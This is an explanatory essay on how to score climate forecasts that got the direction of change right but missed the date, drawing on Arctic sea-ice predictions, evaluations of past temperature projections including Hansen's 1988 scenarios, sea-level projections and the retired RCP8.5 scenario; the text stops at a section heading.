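# Climate forecasts that got the direction right and the date wrong, and how to score them

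## Direction, rate and date as separate parts of a forecast

In The Observer's *Meltdown in the Arctic is speeding up* (2008), the sea-ice modeler Wieslaw Maslowski said that the Arctic would be free of summer ice in five years, which meant 2013. The Arctic still had ice in the summer of 2026. Its extent was 4.60 million square kilometers on September 12, likely the year's minimum, according to the US National Snow and Ice Data Center's *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026).

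The ice had still shrunk. The 20 lowest yearly minimums in the satellite record of nearly 48 years all occurred in the last 20 years, 2007 to 2026. Other forecasts of environmental harm have also named a date that passed without the event, while the change behind the warning continued. People still cite such forecasts as evidence of where things are heading, and critics call that an excuse. The two sides are often thinking of different parts of the same forecast, so it helps to separate those parts. The Arctic forecast contains a direction, a rate, a date, a condition and a human consequence.

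Direction is the sign of the predicted change, here less ice. Rate is how much the quantity changes per year or decade. *How predictable is the first ice-free Arctic summer?* (Jahn, 2016) gave a September ice loss of around 13 percent per decade since the satellite record began in 1979.

The date is when the event should happen, and it is only as clear as the definition of the event. Schweiger, Lindsay and Bitz (2012), in *Arctic Sea Ice Volume*, pointed out that "ice-free" could mean no ice at all or ice below some threshold, and that it could refer to the first such summer or to a high chance of such summers over a decade. Jahn explained that scientists usually mean less than one million square kilometers of ice, because thick ice along the northern coasts of Canada and Greenland will outlast the rest. In her high-emissions simulations, the first ice-free summer came between 2032 and 2053,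 but September was consistently ice-free only from the late 2060s, so two people who expect the same ice loss could still name dates fifteen years apart.

A forecast can also give a range of years instead of a single date. *Probability Assessments of an Ice-Free Arctic* (2019) fits a statistical trend to the ice record and puts the probability that the first effectively ice-free September falls in the 2030s at about 60 percent. The timing error is the difference between the predicted date and the date the event happened. If the event has not happened, the timing error is the time since the predicted date, which is thirteen years so far for the 2013 forecast.

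Some forecasts apply only if a stated condition holds. Climate scientists call these "projections", and the condition is usually a given path of greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC's *AR6 WGI Annex VII*, a glossary from the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, defines a prediction as an attempt to estimate what the climate will actually do, whereas a projection depends on assumptions about society and technology "that may or may not be realised." Conditions can be physical too. Maslowski later gave a date of 2016, plus or minus three years, and Pidcock (2013), in *Could Arctic summers be sea ice-free in three years’ time?*, reported that this date assumed no change in the processes governing ice loss.

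The human consequence is how the physical change affects people, for instance by eroding a coast or opening a shipping route. It is usually why people outside the field have heard of the forecast.

The climate changes partly because of forcing and partly because of internal variability. Forcing, measured in watts per square meter, is the push on the climate from greenhouse gases, aerosols (fine airborne particles, many of which cool the surface by scattering sunlight), the sun and volcanoes. Internal variability is how the climate fluctuates on its own, even when forcing is steady. For example, surface temperatures in the North Atlantic rise and fall from one decade to the next. These fluctuations can hide or exaggerate a trend for years or decades.

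### From a rate error to a timing error

Many dated forecasts have a simple calculation underneath. Take the distance from the present level to the threshold and divide it by the rate:

time to threshold = distance ÷ rate

If the world is 0.6°C below a warming threshold and warms by 0.3°C per decade, it reaches the threshold in 20 years. At 0.2°C per decade, a rate one third lower, it takes 30 years, which is 50% longer. In general, if the true rate is a fraction *k* of the forecast rate, the true wait is the forecast wait divided by *k*. A rate half as large as forecast doubles the wait, and a rate one tenth as large makes it ten times as long. As the true rate approaches zero, the wait grows without limit. If the rate is negative, the quantity is moving away from the threshold, and the forecast direction is wrong too.

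The forecast date is off by less when warming is faster than forecast than when it is slower by the same amount. If the rate had been 0.4°C per decade instead of 0.3, the threshold would have arrived after 15 years, five years early, whereas the equal error on the slow side makes it ten years late. So a forecaster whose rates are too high as often as they are too low, and by equal amounts, will still miss the date by more when the threshold arrives late than when it arrives early.

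Current figures give a sense of scale. Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put human-induced warming at 1.37°C in 2025, measured from the average of 1850–1900, and rising at 0.27°C per decade, with a range of 0.2 to 0.4. That leaves 0.13°C to the 1.5°C threshold and 0.63°C to 2°C. If the rate stayed constant, the waits from 2025 would be:

| Rate (°C per decade) | Years to 1.5°C | Years to 2°C |
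|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3.3 | 15.8 |
| 0.27 | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| 0.2 | 6.5 | 31.5 |

The middle figure for 1.5°C agrees with the University of Leeds' *Major climate report shows Earth is getting hotter faster*, which announced the same findings in June 2026 and put the crossing about four years away. The uncertainty about the rate is the same in both columns, but it makes the crossing date uncertain by about three years for the near threshold and nearly sixteen for the far one. A forecaster who names a date for a distant threshold can therefore get the date badly wrong even with a good estimate of the rate.

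Arctic sea ice shows how widely a forecast date can vary when the recent rate is close to zero, even if the long-run direction stays the same. Thoman (2026), in *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum*, found the typical yearly minimum down 34 percent from the early 1980s, with no significant trend since 2007. England, Polvani and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal Arctic Sea Ice Loss in the Last 20 Years*, measured the September trend over 2005–2024 at a loss of 0.35 million square kilometers per decade in one data set and 0.29 in another. From the 2026 minimum, the ice would have to shrink by 3.6 million square kilometers to fall below one million. At 0.35 per decade, that would take about a century. At the fastest 20-year rate on record, that of 1993–2012, which was four to five times higher, it would take 20 to 26 years. Neither recent trend can be distinguished from zero given the year-to-year variation,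 so extrapolating from them cannot rule out that the ice never falls below one million. None of these numbers is a sensible forecast, because the recent rate is unlikely to last. The simulations that England and colleagues examined all return toward the long-term rate of loss.

A model can be wrong about how far the ice has to decline as well as how fast it declines. One climate model that Schweiger and colleagues discussed had about 30 percent more September ice by volume than their best reconstruction of the real Arctic. They had to shift the model's whole series by 20 years to align the two.

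### Other sources of timing error

Internal variability would make dates uncertain even with a perfect model. Jahn and her coauthors ran a single climate model 40 times through the twenty-first century, with the same physics and slightly different starting conditions. The date of the first ice-free summer varied by around two decades across the runs. This spread came entirely from the simulated climate's own variability, so improving the model would not narrow it.

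Internal variability can speed up ice loss or slow it down. England and colleagues cite several studies which conclude that it contributed at least as much as human influence to the steep losses of the 2000s, which encouraged people to name early dates. Since then it seems to have slowed the loss. In the collections of model runs they searched, nearly 20 percent showed as little September loss over 2005–2024 as the real Arctic did, though the share ranged from none to about 40 percent depending on the model. A pause of that length is therefore not very surprising, and they gave it about an even chance of lasting another five years and a one-in-four chance of lasting ten. A pause can also end abruptly. In July 2026 the National Oceanography Centre (2026), a British research institute, reported that the apparent slowdown in winter ice loss had ended, because adding the very low winters of 2025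 and 2026 to the record made the 20-year trend a significant decline again.

A forecaster can also fit the wrong curve to past data. Extrapolating means extending a line or curve fitted to the record until it reaches the threshold, so the curve's shape determines the date. Schweiger and colleagues argued that straight lines, quadratics and exponentials are all poorly suited to Arctic ice, because models show the decline flattening as the ice gets thin. Thin ice loses heat to the winter air faster than thick ice, so it grows back faster, and onshore winds pile up unusually persistent ice against northern Greenland. An S-shaped curve allows for some flattening, but even that gave a much earlier ice-free date than the climate model they compared it with. In *But you said the ice was going to disappear in 10 years!*, the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (cited as Gavin, 2025) recalled a further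 warning sign, which was that the same fitting methods gave vastly different dates when people applied them to the ice's area instead of its volume or thickness.

Even the right type of curve may give the wrong date. Schweiger and colleagues took several runs of one climate model, fitted an S-shaped curve to the years 1979–2011 in each, and extended the curves. The results diverged widely, although every run had the same physics and the same greenhouse gases, because each fit treated that run's natural swings as part of the trend. A close fit to thirty years of data is therefore weak evidence for the date the curve predicts. The choice of method alone can move that date by decades. *When will the summer Arctic be nearly sea ice free?* compares three approaches and gets 2020 or earlier from extrapolating ice volume, 2030 give or take ten years from assuming a few more sudden losses, and 2040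 or later from climate models.

A model may calculate the right amount of warming for a given amount of carbon dioxide and still give the wrong year, because emissions departed from the path its users assumed. According to *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (Gavin, 2019), some early projections assumed a carbon dioxide concentration of 450 parts per million by 2020. Forster and colleagues give 425.6 for 2025. The emissions path matters far less for the date of the first ice-free Arctic summer than for the date when such summers become consistent. Jahn found that the choice between a high and a moderate path added only about five years to the uncertainty in the first date, a quarter of what internal variability contributed. On the moderate path, only a few of her simulations had consistently ice-free summers by 2080.

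The human consequences of a physical change follow their own timetable. The IPCC glossary *Annex I* defines a "climatic impact-driver" as a physical climate condition that affects society or ecosystems, with effects that may be harmful, beneficial, neutral or mixed, depending on how much the affected system can tolerate. It defines adaptation as adjustment to the actual or expected climate to limit harm or take advantage of opportunities. Suppose a forecaster says that the sea will drive people out of a coastal town by 2040. If the sea rises as forecast but the town builds a wall and people stay, the forecast is right about the direction and rate but wrong about the consequence. Harm can also come before the physical milestone. Jahn called the one-million threshold largely symbolic, since coastal erosion and the loss of animal habitat will take hold long before the ice gets that low.

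Disputes about wildlife have the same structure. *Gore says his global warming predictions have come true* (2019), an opinion piece in Issues & Insights, disputed former US vice president Al Gore's claim that melting habitat was forcing polar bears "off the planet" by replying that there may be four times as many polar bears as in the 1960s. The number of bears and the decline of the ice are separate questions, and evidence about one does not settle a claim about the other.

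### Three answers to a missed date

When a dated forecast fails and the change goes on, people respond in three ways.

Some hold that the direction was the main claim. Maslowski and Gore, who repeated the Arctic date, were warning that the Arctic was losing its summer ice, and it has been. On this view, the year was the least important part of the message, a guess at when a real process would finish, and anyone who took the warning seriously learned something true about where the Arctic was heading. Those who hold this view therefore think it fair to keep citing the forecast as an early and correct reading of the trend. Fact-checkers do not go that far, but they also point to the trend. Snopes found that Gore had cherry-picked the science, then stressed that, "from a broad perspective," summer ice has been declining. PolitiFact's *Chart on Arctic sea ice extent has no bearing on Al Gore*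 calls the prediction "famously wrong" but also cites an average decline of 12.6 percent per decade since 1980.

Others count a forecast as wrong if it missed its date. The American Spectator's *The Arctic Still Isn’t ‘Ice Free’ Despite Alarmism* objects that Gore said 2013 and "the Arctic is still full of ice." People who take this view need not deny the trend. Issues & Insights accepts that Arctic ice is declining, but treats the fact-checkers' mention of it as a way of going easy on an ally. These critics' deeper objection is that the date made the forecast checkable and newsworthy, and if its defenders may drop the date once it has passed, no single year's observations could count against them. The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "off-on-timing defense" for the reply that the event has not happened yet but will. Keith Woollard, a reader commenting under Gavin's 2025 post, objected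 similarly to the reply that something "wasn't a prediction, it was a projection," and thought failed predictions were the greatest obstacle to public support for cutting emissions. The policy scholar Roger Pielke Jr., commenting under Gavin's 2019 post, saw no point in blaming a modeler for failing to foresee energy use or policy. His narrower demand was that the forecast temperatures be checked against the record, and he found it "amazing how resistant some people" were to that.

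The remaining option is to score the parts separately, so that a forecaster can earn credit for the direction, lose it for the date, and receive a separate mark for the rate. Gavin defends one such split. He argues that it is useful to judge a model's physics apart from its guess about emissions, because future emissions depend on human behavior and not on physical systems. He adds that the correction is not always straightforward, because scientists remain unsure how large the actual forcing was, mainly because of aerosols. Another commenter under that post, writing as Atomsk's Sanakan, compared the problem to medicine. A doctor tells patients how much their risk of cancer will rise if they smoke no packs a day, one pack or two, and the patients then smoke one and a half. That would not mean the doctor's estimates had failed. Testing them means comparing the predicted increase in risk for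 a given amount of smoking with the increase the patients actually suffered.

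## Old temperature and sea-level projections checked against the record

*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared projections of global temperature going back to 1970 with the temperatures that followed. It also checked whether each projection gave the right amount of warming for the forcing it assumed.

"Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections" covers papers published up to the early 1990s that projected global temperature for at least two future dates and gave the carbon dioxide concentrations behind the projections. Eleven papers qualified, with 14 projections between them. Most later work of this kind fed into the IPCC's assessment reports, so the study adds the main projections from the first three reports, for a total of 17. It leaves the fourth report, from 2007, out of the main count because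 ten years of data were too few for a strong test. Each comparison runs from the year of publication to 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came sooner, so modelers could not have tuned their models to the temperatures used to test them.

The selection rule excludes any forecast without a stated path for carbon dioxide, so the results apply to modelers' projections and not to the dated warnings that politicians and newspapers passed on. The 17 projections are also not independent trials, since five come from two papers by the NASA climate scientist James Hansen and his coworkers. Gavin Schmidt, one of the four researchers who did the check, works at the NASA institute where Hansen's group built its 1988 model. But the team published its data and code so that critics could examine the work, and at least one has done so.

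Ten of the 17 projections of temperature over time were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero. Four were too warm: one by the economist William Nordhaus (1977), one by Schneider and Thompson (1981), and Hansen's 1988 Scenarios A and B. Three were too cool: Rasool and Schneider (1971), one of Hansen's two 1981 projections, and his 1988 Scenario C.

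The team also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and below 0 for a projection that does worse than assuming no change. The average was 0.69, and all 17 scored above zero. They all had the direction right, since a projection of cooling would have scored below zero while the world warmed. This was harder than it sounds in the 1970s, because scientists then thought the world had been cooling for a few decades, and extending that trend would have given the wrong direction.

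### Taking out the guess about emissions

For the other comparison the team calculated an "implied TCR" for each projection and for the real climate. TCR stands for transient climate response, which is how much the world has warmed by the time a gradual rise has doubled its carbon dioxide. The formula is

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT ÷ ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in human-caused forcing, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, which they set at 3.7 watts per square meter. They estimated ΔT ÷ ΔF by fitting a line to temperature plotted against forcing. If the world warms by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square meter, the implied TCR is 1.85°C.

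Dividing warming by forcing removes the effect of the modeler's guess about how fast forcing would grow. If a modeler assumed twice the forcing that occurred and so projected twice the warming, the temperature projection would be badly wrong but the implied TCR would be exactly right. The division does not remove the effect of internal variability on observed temperatures or the uncertainty about the size of the real forcing.

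On implied TCR, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, including five that had failed on temperature, among them Hansen's Scenarios A and B. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection was the only one that passed on temperature but failed on implied TCR. It tracked the observed warming closely, with a skill score of 0.91, but gave too much warming per unit of forcing. Several models of that period were too sensitive because they assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once, ignoring the heat the ocean absorbs. Their forcing was also too low because they left out every influence except carbon dioxide, and this roughly cancelled the first error, so a good temperature match can mislead.

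The average skill score on implied TCR was again 0.69, even though the number of consistent projections rose from 10 to 14. Correcting for forcing changed which projections looked good without making the group more accurate. Some of the 14 also passed on weak evidence. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection counts as consistent, but its skill on implied TCR could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.94.

### Hansen's three scenarios

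Hansen's 1988 projections became the most disputed of the set, partly because they featured prominently in testimony to the US Congress that year. He ran one model under three scenarios for future emissions and called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible of the three." The table gives Hausfather and colleagues' results for 1988–2017.

| | Scenario A | Scenario B | Scenario C |
|---|---|---|---|
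| Assumption | Emissions at the high extreme | A middle path | Drastic cuts, with forcing roughly flat after 2000 |
| Growth of forcing | 97% too fast | 27% too fast | Too slow |
| Warming | Too much | About 54% too much | Too little |
| Implied TCR | Consistent | Consistent | Too high |
| Skill on temperature | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.66 |
| Skill on implied TCR | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.28 |

Scenario C came closest to the observed temperatures, although the cuts it assumed never happened. Scoring the three scenarios on temperature alone would therefore have ranked the one with the least realistic assumption first.

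Scenario B's carbon dioxide was close to what occurred. Its excess forcing came mainly from methane and halocarbons, industrial gases that include the old refrigerants. If warming is proportional to forcing, the 54 percent excess is roughly the product of the forcing error and the model's own error. Dividing 1.54 by the forcing error of 1.27 gives 1.21, so the model produced about 21 percent more warming per unit of forcing than the real climate did. Forcing therefore accounts for somewhat more than half of the miss. Part of the remainder arises because the model trends use air temperature everywhere, whereas the observations use water temperature over the oceans. The team estimated that this difference makes model trends look about 7 percent too high. Allowing for it leaves a model error of around 13 percent, well within the uncertainty.

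The same figures give a timing error. Scenario B warmed 54 percent faster than the world did, so it reached the warming observed from 1988 to 2017 in about 19 years instead of 29. A forecaster who used it to date that level of warming would have named 2007, ten years early. With the right forcing, the same model would have given about 2012, five years early. If the rate error stayed at 54 percent, an event that Scenario B put 30 years ahead would take 46 years.

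This way of splitting the error has limits, because implied TCR is a fair test of a model's physics only when the assumed forcing grew at roughly the real rate. Hansen's three scenarios all came from one model, but they give different implied TCRs. In Scenario A, forcing rises so fast that the ocean lags behind, and the warming per unit of forcing comes out low. In Scenario C, forcing stops rising but the ocean keeps catching up, so temperature climbs while forcing barely changes, and the ratio comes out high.

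### McKitrick's objection

On the blog Climate Etc., the economist Ross McKitrick called the study interesting and valuable but argued that it could not support its conclusions about the models.

McKitrick estimated the effects of Mount Pinatubo and El Niño on the observed temperature trend for 1988–2017 and removed them. Pinatubo's 1991 eruption cooled the planet near the start of the period, which steepened the warming trend, and El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, also affected the slope. The adjustment lowered the observed trend from 0.20°C to 0.15°C per decade, compared with 0.30°C for Scenario A, 0.28°C for Scenario B and 0.12°C for Scenario C. Only Scenario C then matched the observations, and by his figures Scenario B's timing error grew from about 8 years to more than 13. The projection in the IPCC's 1990 report was also too warm, and the one in its 1995 report was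 too cool.

Removing the Pinatubo eruption from the temperature record, as McKitrick did, is reasonable to try, but it weakens the projections less than it seems to. His own test found no significant difference between the raw and adjusted trends. He also treated Pinatubo as something that models do not simulate in advance, whereas Hausfather and colleagues note that Scenarios B and C did include volcanic eruptions. The comparison is therefore uneven, because he removed an eruption from the record but left one in the projection. Scenario C does match the adjusted record, but it assumed that forcing would stop rising after 2000, and forcing kept rising.

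McKitrick's other objection is statistical. Two series that both climb over time can appear closely related even when neither affects the other. Economists call a series nonstationary if it drifts without returning to a fixed level or trend line, and they distrust ordinary regressions that use one. McKitrick's tests indicated that forcing is nonstationary while temperature stays near a straight trend. He concluded that the team should not have regressed one on the other, and that its narrow error ranges were spurious. He then regressed yearly changes in temperature on yearly changes in forcing. The resulting ranges for the observed TCR ran from negative values to implausibly high ones. The models still did not differ significantly from observations, but the ranges were so wide that almost any model would have passed this test.

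McKitrick is right that thirty years of data pin down the transient climate response (TCR) poorly, but that doesn't mean temperature and forcing are unrelated. Physics gives a reason to expect temperature to follow slow changes in forcing, and no such reason exists for two arbitrary economic series. Tests for nonstationarity are also unreliable on samples this short. Using only yearly changes discards the slow, cumulative response that the test is meant to measure, a drawback McKitrick acknowledged. His result is better read as inconclusive than as evidence against the models.

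The objection is strongest against the projections from the 1970s. In a comment on McKitrick's post, Nic Lewis noted that total forcing has grown more than 50 percent faster than forcing from carbon dioxide alone since 1970. If a model that included only carbon dioxide still matched the observed warming, it must have been much too sensitive. Hausfather and colleagues make a similar point about the same models, so the two sides largely agree here. The early modelers got the direction right and, partly by luck, came close on the rate.

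More recent data weaken McKitrick's case in one respect. Forster and colleagues estimate current human-induced warming at 0.27°C per decade, which also leaves out the effects of El Niño and volcanoes and is far above 0.15°C. The lower rate would therefore have been a poor guide to the years ahead. The newer estimate does not make Scenario B's dates correct, since they were for an earlier period.

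### Beating a simple forecast

A skill score depends on the baseline used for comparison. Hausfather and colleagues used a baseline of no change, which is easy to beat once the world is clearly warming, so Scenario B scored 0.48 even though it overestimated the warming by half.

Forecasting researchers usually also ask that a complicated method be compared with simple ones. In *Validation and forecasting accuracy in models of climate change*, Fildes and Kourentzes (2011) criticized climate modelers and the IPCC's chapter on evaluating models for neglecting this standard practice. They compared a leading British climate model's forecasts for 10 and 20 years ahead with those of simple statistical methods that extend past temperatures. The statistical methods were at least as accurate for global temperature. Their trends also contained information that the climate model's forecasts lacked, so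 Fildes and Kourentzes recommended combining the two. They regarded their results as further evidence of warming.

This finding limits how much credit a modeler should get for a correct ten-year forecast, because once a trend is established, extending it in a straight line may do as well. That method would have failed in 1970, when the recent trend pointed the wrong way. It also can't show how emissions affect temperature, since it gives the same projection whatever happens to emissions. Hansen's model gave three projections, one for each emissions scenario, so that they could be compared. Fildes and Kourentzes found only limited evidence that annual carbon dioxide emissions help to predict temperature 10 or 20 years later, which is a reason to test models over longer periods, where different emissions have time to produce different temperatures.

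### Sea level since the 1990s

In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist and Sönke Dangendorf compared the sea-level projection in the IPCC's second assessment report, published in 1996, with three decades of satellite measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC's most likely projection was a rise of almost 8 centimeters over the following 30 years, and the sea rose 9 centimeters.

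The timing error is small and in the opposite direction from Hansen's. NASA researchers found that the rate of sea-level rise doubled over the period. At the faster recent rate, the sea takes two to three years to rise a centimeter, so it reached the projected level about two to three years early.

"Spot on" is a fair description of the projected total, but too generous for the estimates of the individual sources. The IPCC underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimeters. Since the total was only about 1 centimeter too low, its estimates for the other sources, taken together, must have been more than a centimeter too high. These errors partly canceled out, as errors did in the temperature models of the 1970s, which made the total look better than the reasoning behind it.

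The ice-sheet error matters more for later dates than it did for this one. *Improved closure of the global mean sea level budget from observational advances* estimates that sea level rose 3.41 millimeters a year over 1993–2023, or about 10 centimeters in 30 years. It attributes 43 percent of the rise to the expansion of warming seawater, 17 percent to Greenland and 13 percent to Antarctica. The ice sheets therefore added roughly 3 centimeters, while the 1996 report had allowed for 1 at most. At the time, scientists knew little about how warm ocean water can destabilize Antarctic ice from below. A projection with an error like that can still be close to the total while the ice sheets contribute little, but not if they become the main source of the rise.

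### The record through 2026

The world has warmed considerably since the 2017 cutoff. The WMO, the United Nations weather agency, puts the 2023–2025 average at 1.48°C above pre-industrial levels, give or take 0.13°C. In early November 2026, the European Union's climate monitor, Copernicus, judged it virtually certain that 2026 would be the second calendar year above 1.5°C, after 2024 (Xinhua, *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold*, 2026). In preliminary data, that November was the first month above 2°C, at 2.05°C (B.T., *November slog global varmerekord*, 2026).

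One month above 2°C does not mean that the world has reached 2°C, because forecasters and governments use the long-term average. An exceptionally strong El Niño was adding heat on top of the human-caused warming. Ending a comparison in November 2026 would make models that overestimate warming look more accurate, just as starting one shortly before the Pinatubo eruption steepens the observed trend. The yearly ranking also depends on the data. Copernicus gave 2026 about a 20 percent chance of matching or beating 2024, while *State of the climate* (Hausfather, 2026) gave it a 67 percent chance of beating 2024 on an average of six data sets.

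*ClimateBench v2.0* (Watson-Parris, Tobin and colleagues, October 2026) handles these problems more carefully by reserving all observations since 2015 for testing. Current climate models use historical data only up to 2014, so their developers could not have tuned them to later years. Nearly a third of all warming to date occurred in those years. Earlier checks of this kind came decades after the projections, when the models were long obsolete, but this one applies to models that scientists still use.

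The team also measured how much a decade of new data improves a forecast. They treated one climate model's simulated history as the real world and used it to forecast warming by 2050. Data up to 2014 left a range of almost 1°C. A climate that is very sensitive to greenhouse gases but strongly cooled by aerosols looks much the same over that period as one that is less sensitive and less cooled. Adding data from 2015–2025 helped to tell the two apart, cutting the variance of the forecast by about half and centering it on the right answer. Nearly all of this information came from how warm the decade was compared with earlier ones, since the trend within the decade was mostly internal variability.

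McKitrick's complaint about short records holds for a ten-year trend, which is nearly useless. A ten-year average compared with earlier decades is more useful, but it is still a single number, and a better model can score worse on it by chance. Watson-Parris and colleagues therefore use global warming only to flag models that are inconsistent with what happened, not to rank them. They also treat a link between a good score now and accuracy in 2050 as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

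The forcing inputs to the simulations are also incomplete. They omit a 2020 rule that cut sulfur in ship fuel, which reduced some of the pollution that cools the climate, and a 2022 volcanic eruption that put water vapor into the stratosphere. A comparison with the record would count any resulting warming or cooling as model error, even though it came from missing inputs.

### When the condition fails

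Hansen projected too much forcing, but actual forcing also rose, so researchers could still compare projected and observed warming per unit of forcing. Some scenarios differ so much from what happened that little can be compared. The best-known is RCP8.5, a scenario of very high emissions named for its forcing of 8.5 watts per square meter in 2100. Scientists used it and its successor, SSP5-8.5, in thousands of projections of severe warming.

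The researchers who design the scenarios for the IPCC's next assessment have now dropped it. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) write that emissions that high "have become implausible," citing the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and recent emission trends. Their new High scenario is meant to represent the highest plausible emissions and assumes that governments roll back existing climate policies. They call plausibility a subjective judgment, attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and accept that the future may fall outside the range.

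Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the old and new emissions paths through the same simple climate model. The world warms by 3.3°C in 2100 under the new High scenario, with a range of 2.6 to 4.4°C, compared with 4.7°C under the old SSP5-8.5. Total emissions from 2024 to 2100 are half as large in the High scenario as in SSP5-8.5. Under the Medium scenario, which assumes policies stay as they were in 2025, warming reaches 2.9°C.

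*On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, argues that the RCP8.5 scenario was never a forecast. The paper responds to US President Donald Trump's declaration that the United Nations had admitted its projections were wrong. When the scenario's designers published it in 2011, it was at around the 90th percentile of the paths researchers had produced for a world without climate policy. It required carbon dioxide emissions to triple and coal use to rise fivefold by 2100. Many scientists and commentators nevertheless presented it as "business as usual," which the paper attributes partly to poor communication between the energy modelers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

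RCP8.5 was a condition of the projections that used it, so its failure to come about is no evidence against the climate models. But a researcher who dropped that condition and wrote that the world was heading for nearly 5°C was also making a claim about emissions, and that claim was wrong.

The assumptions behind a projection should be scored too, particularly if their errors all lean one way. Hausfather and colleagues found that most of the old projections overestimated carbon dioxide, some by as much as 40 parts per million. McKitrick drew attention to this result, which the team had placed in an appendix, and argued that only the bottom of the IPCC's range had been realistic since the 1990s. A forecaster whose assumptions are too high decade after decade cannot keep attributing the errors to chance. Some assumptions have been too low, though. The lowest of the previous scenarios assumed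 that emissions would fall quickly after 2020. They did not, and the designers have had to raise the bottom of the range as well.

It is harder to say how much of the lower outlook is due to real progress. Projected warming in 2100 is about 1.7°C lower under current policies than under SSP5-8.5. Hausfather, Peters and Forster attribute about 0.7°C of that gap to policy and cheaper technology, and the rest to SSP5-8.5 never having been a likely starting point. They get this figure by assuming that the world had been heading for around 3.5°C, the average of the no-policy scenarios. The split is an estimate because nobody can observe what would have happened without the changes in policy and technology.

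For some outcomes, the revision amounts to a delay. By 2150, the High scenario reaches roughly the warming that RCP8.5 reaches by 2100. If emissions followed the High scenario, someone who had relied on RCP8.5 would have been right about the direction but expected that warming about 50 years too early.

### Below the global average

The projections that succeeded in these checks were for global averages of quantities that change fairly smoothly. Their success is good evidence about the rate of change and the physics linking temperature to forcing, but it does not automatically extend to a particular place. Fildes and Kourentzes found more deficiencies in regional forecasts than in global ones, and Watson-Parris and colleagues expect regional changes to be harder to constrain. Sea level also rises unevenly. For Dangendorf, the remaining challenge is turning a global figure into a usable projection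 for a place like south Louisiana.

Current sea-level projections allow for a small and uncertain chance that part of an ice sheet collapses abruptly before 2100. The total rise stayed close to the projection for thirty years without a collapse, but that is weak evidence about whether one will happen, because a model can track a slow rise well and still be wrong about the point at which the ice collapses.

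The tests do not cover the consequences for people. Van Vuuren and colleagues leave climate damage out of their scenarios so that other researchers can add its effects on farming, health or the economy without counting them twice. A temperature projection built on such a scenario therefore includes no prediction about famine or people fleeing the coast.

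## Dated forecasts of an ice-free Arctic summer

Global averages change fairly smoothly, which helped the temperature and sea-level projections. Arctic summer ice varies much more from year to year. Researchers have tried to date its disappearance in two main ways. Some extrapolated recent losses and got dates that have now passed. Others used climate models, which for years simulated slower ice loss than was observed.

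### Where 2013 and 2016 came from

According to the news site ThinkProgress, Maslowski, who worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, told a seminar in 2006 that if the recent trend lasted another ten years, until about 2016, "we could be ice free in the summer." In September 2007 the ice shrank to a record low of 4.13 million square kilometers, and at a scientific meeting that December he gave the date as 2013. *Arctic summers ice free by 2013* (2007), a blog's copy of a BBC report, quotes him adding that even this might be "already too conservative," because his projection left out the low summers of 2005 and 2007.

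Maslowski got his date by drawing a straight line through his model's ice volume and extending it, as Gavin explains. The model was one of the most detailed sea-ice models of the time, and it calculated the ice that would have resulted from the observed weather of past years. Because it needed observed weather, it could not run into the future, and his run stopped in 2004.

Volume was a sensible quantity to watch. Ice can thin a great deal before it covers much less ocean, so a satellite picture of its area may hide how little is left. Maslowski, Clement Kinney and colleagues (2012), in *The Future of Arctic Sea Ice*, reported that between 1979 and 2002 September ice in the model thinned by about 44 percent, while its extent fell by only about 16 percent. (Extent is the area of ocean with at least 15 percent ice cover.)

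The weakness was the choice of years. The same paper gives trends in autumn ice volume for several periods, and estimates that slightly less than 9,000 cubic kilometers remained in autumn 2007. Dividing 9,000 by each rate of loss gives very different dates:

| Years the line covers | Change per year (km³) | Time until the ice is gone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979–1996 | +109 | Never | None |
| 1979–2004 | −343 | 26 years | 2034 |
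| 1996–2004 | −1,636 | 5.5 years | 2013 |
| 1996–2007, with satellite data added | −1,120 | 8 years | 2015 |

The 1996–2004 line falls almost five times as fast as the 1979–2004 line, although both come from the same model and end in the same year. Maslowski and his coauthors had a reason to start in 1996, since the loss had sped up around then by a statistically significant amount. But that doesn't show that the new rate would last, since a rate that had changed once could change again.

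The 2012 paper used the slowest of the recent rates of ice loss, 1,120 cubic kilometers a year, and projected a nearly ice-free summer in "2016 ± 3 years." It also gave the trend a standard deviation of 2,353 cubic kilometers a year, more than twice the trend. If that figure is the uncertainty in the trend, the data were consistent with growing ice, and a range of three years either way was far too narrow. If it instead measures how much individual years differ from the trend line, a range of two or three years is reasonable, but only if we already know that the trend will continue.

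Maslowski and colleagues acknowledged the high uncertainty and called their estimate a lower bound, the early end of the plausible dates. Others made it sound stronger. BBC News' *New warning on Arctic sea ice melt* had reported in 2011 that 2016 was the "best guess" of a new model that coupled ice, ocean and atmosphere. Two years later a blog on The Guardian's site attributed the date to the US Navy. Maslowski told Pidcock that both descriptions were wrong because the date came from the older method of extending past trends, his team had not yet used the new model to forecast an ice-free summer, and the figure was not the Navy's prediction.

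Whether the forecast failed depends on its wording. The 2012 wording gave a lower bound, which would be wrong only if an ice-free summer had come earlier, so it has not been proved wrong. The "best guess" failed because its range ended in 2019 without an ice-free summer. The 2013 date had failed years before that.

### Gore's use of the dates

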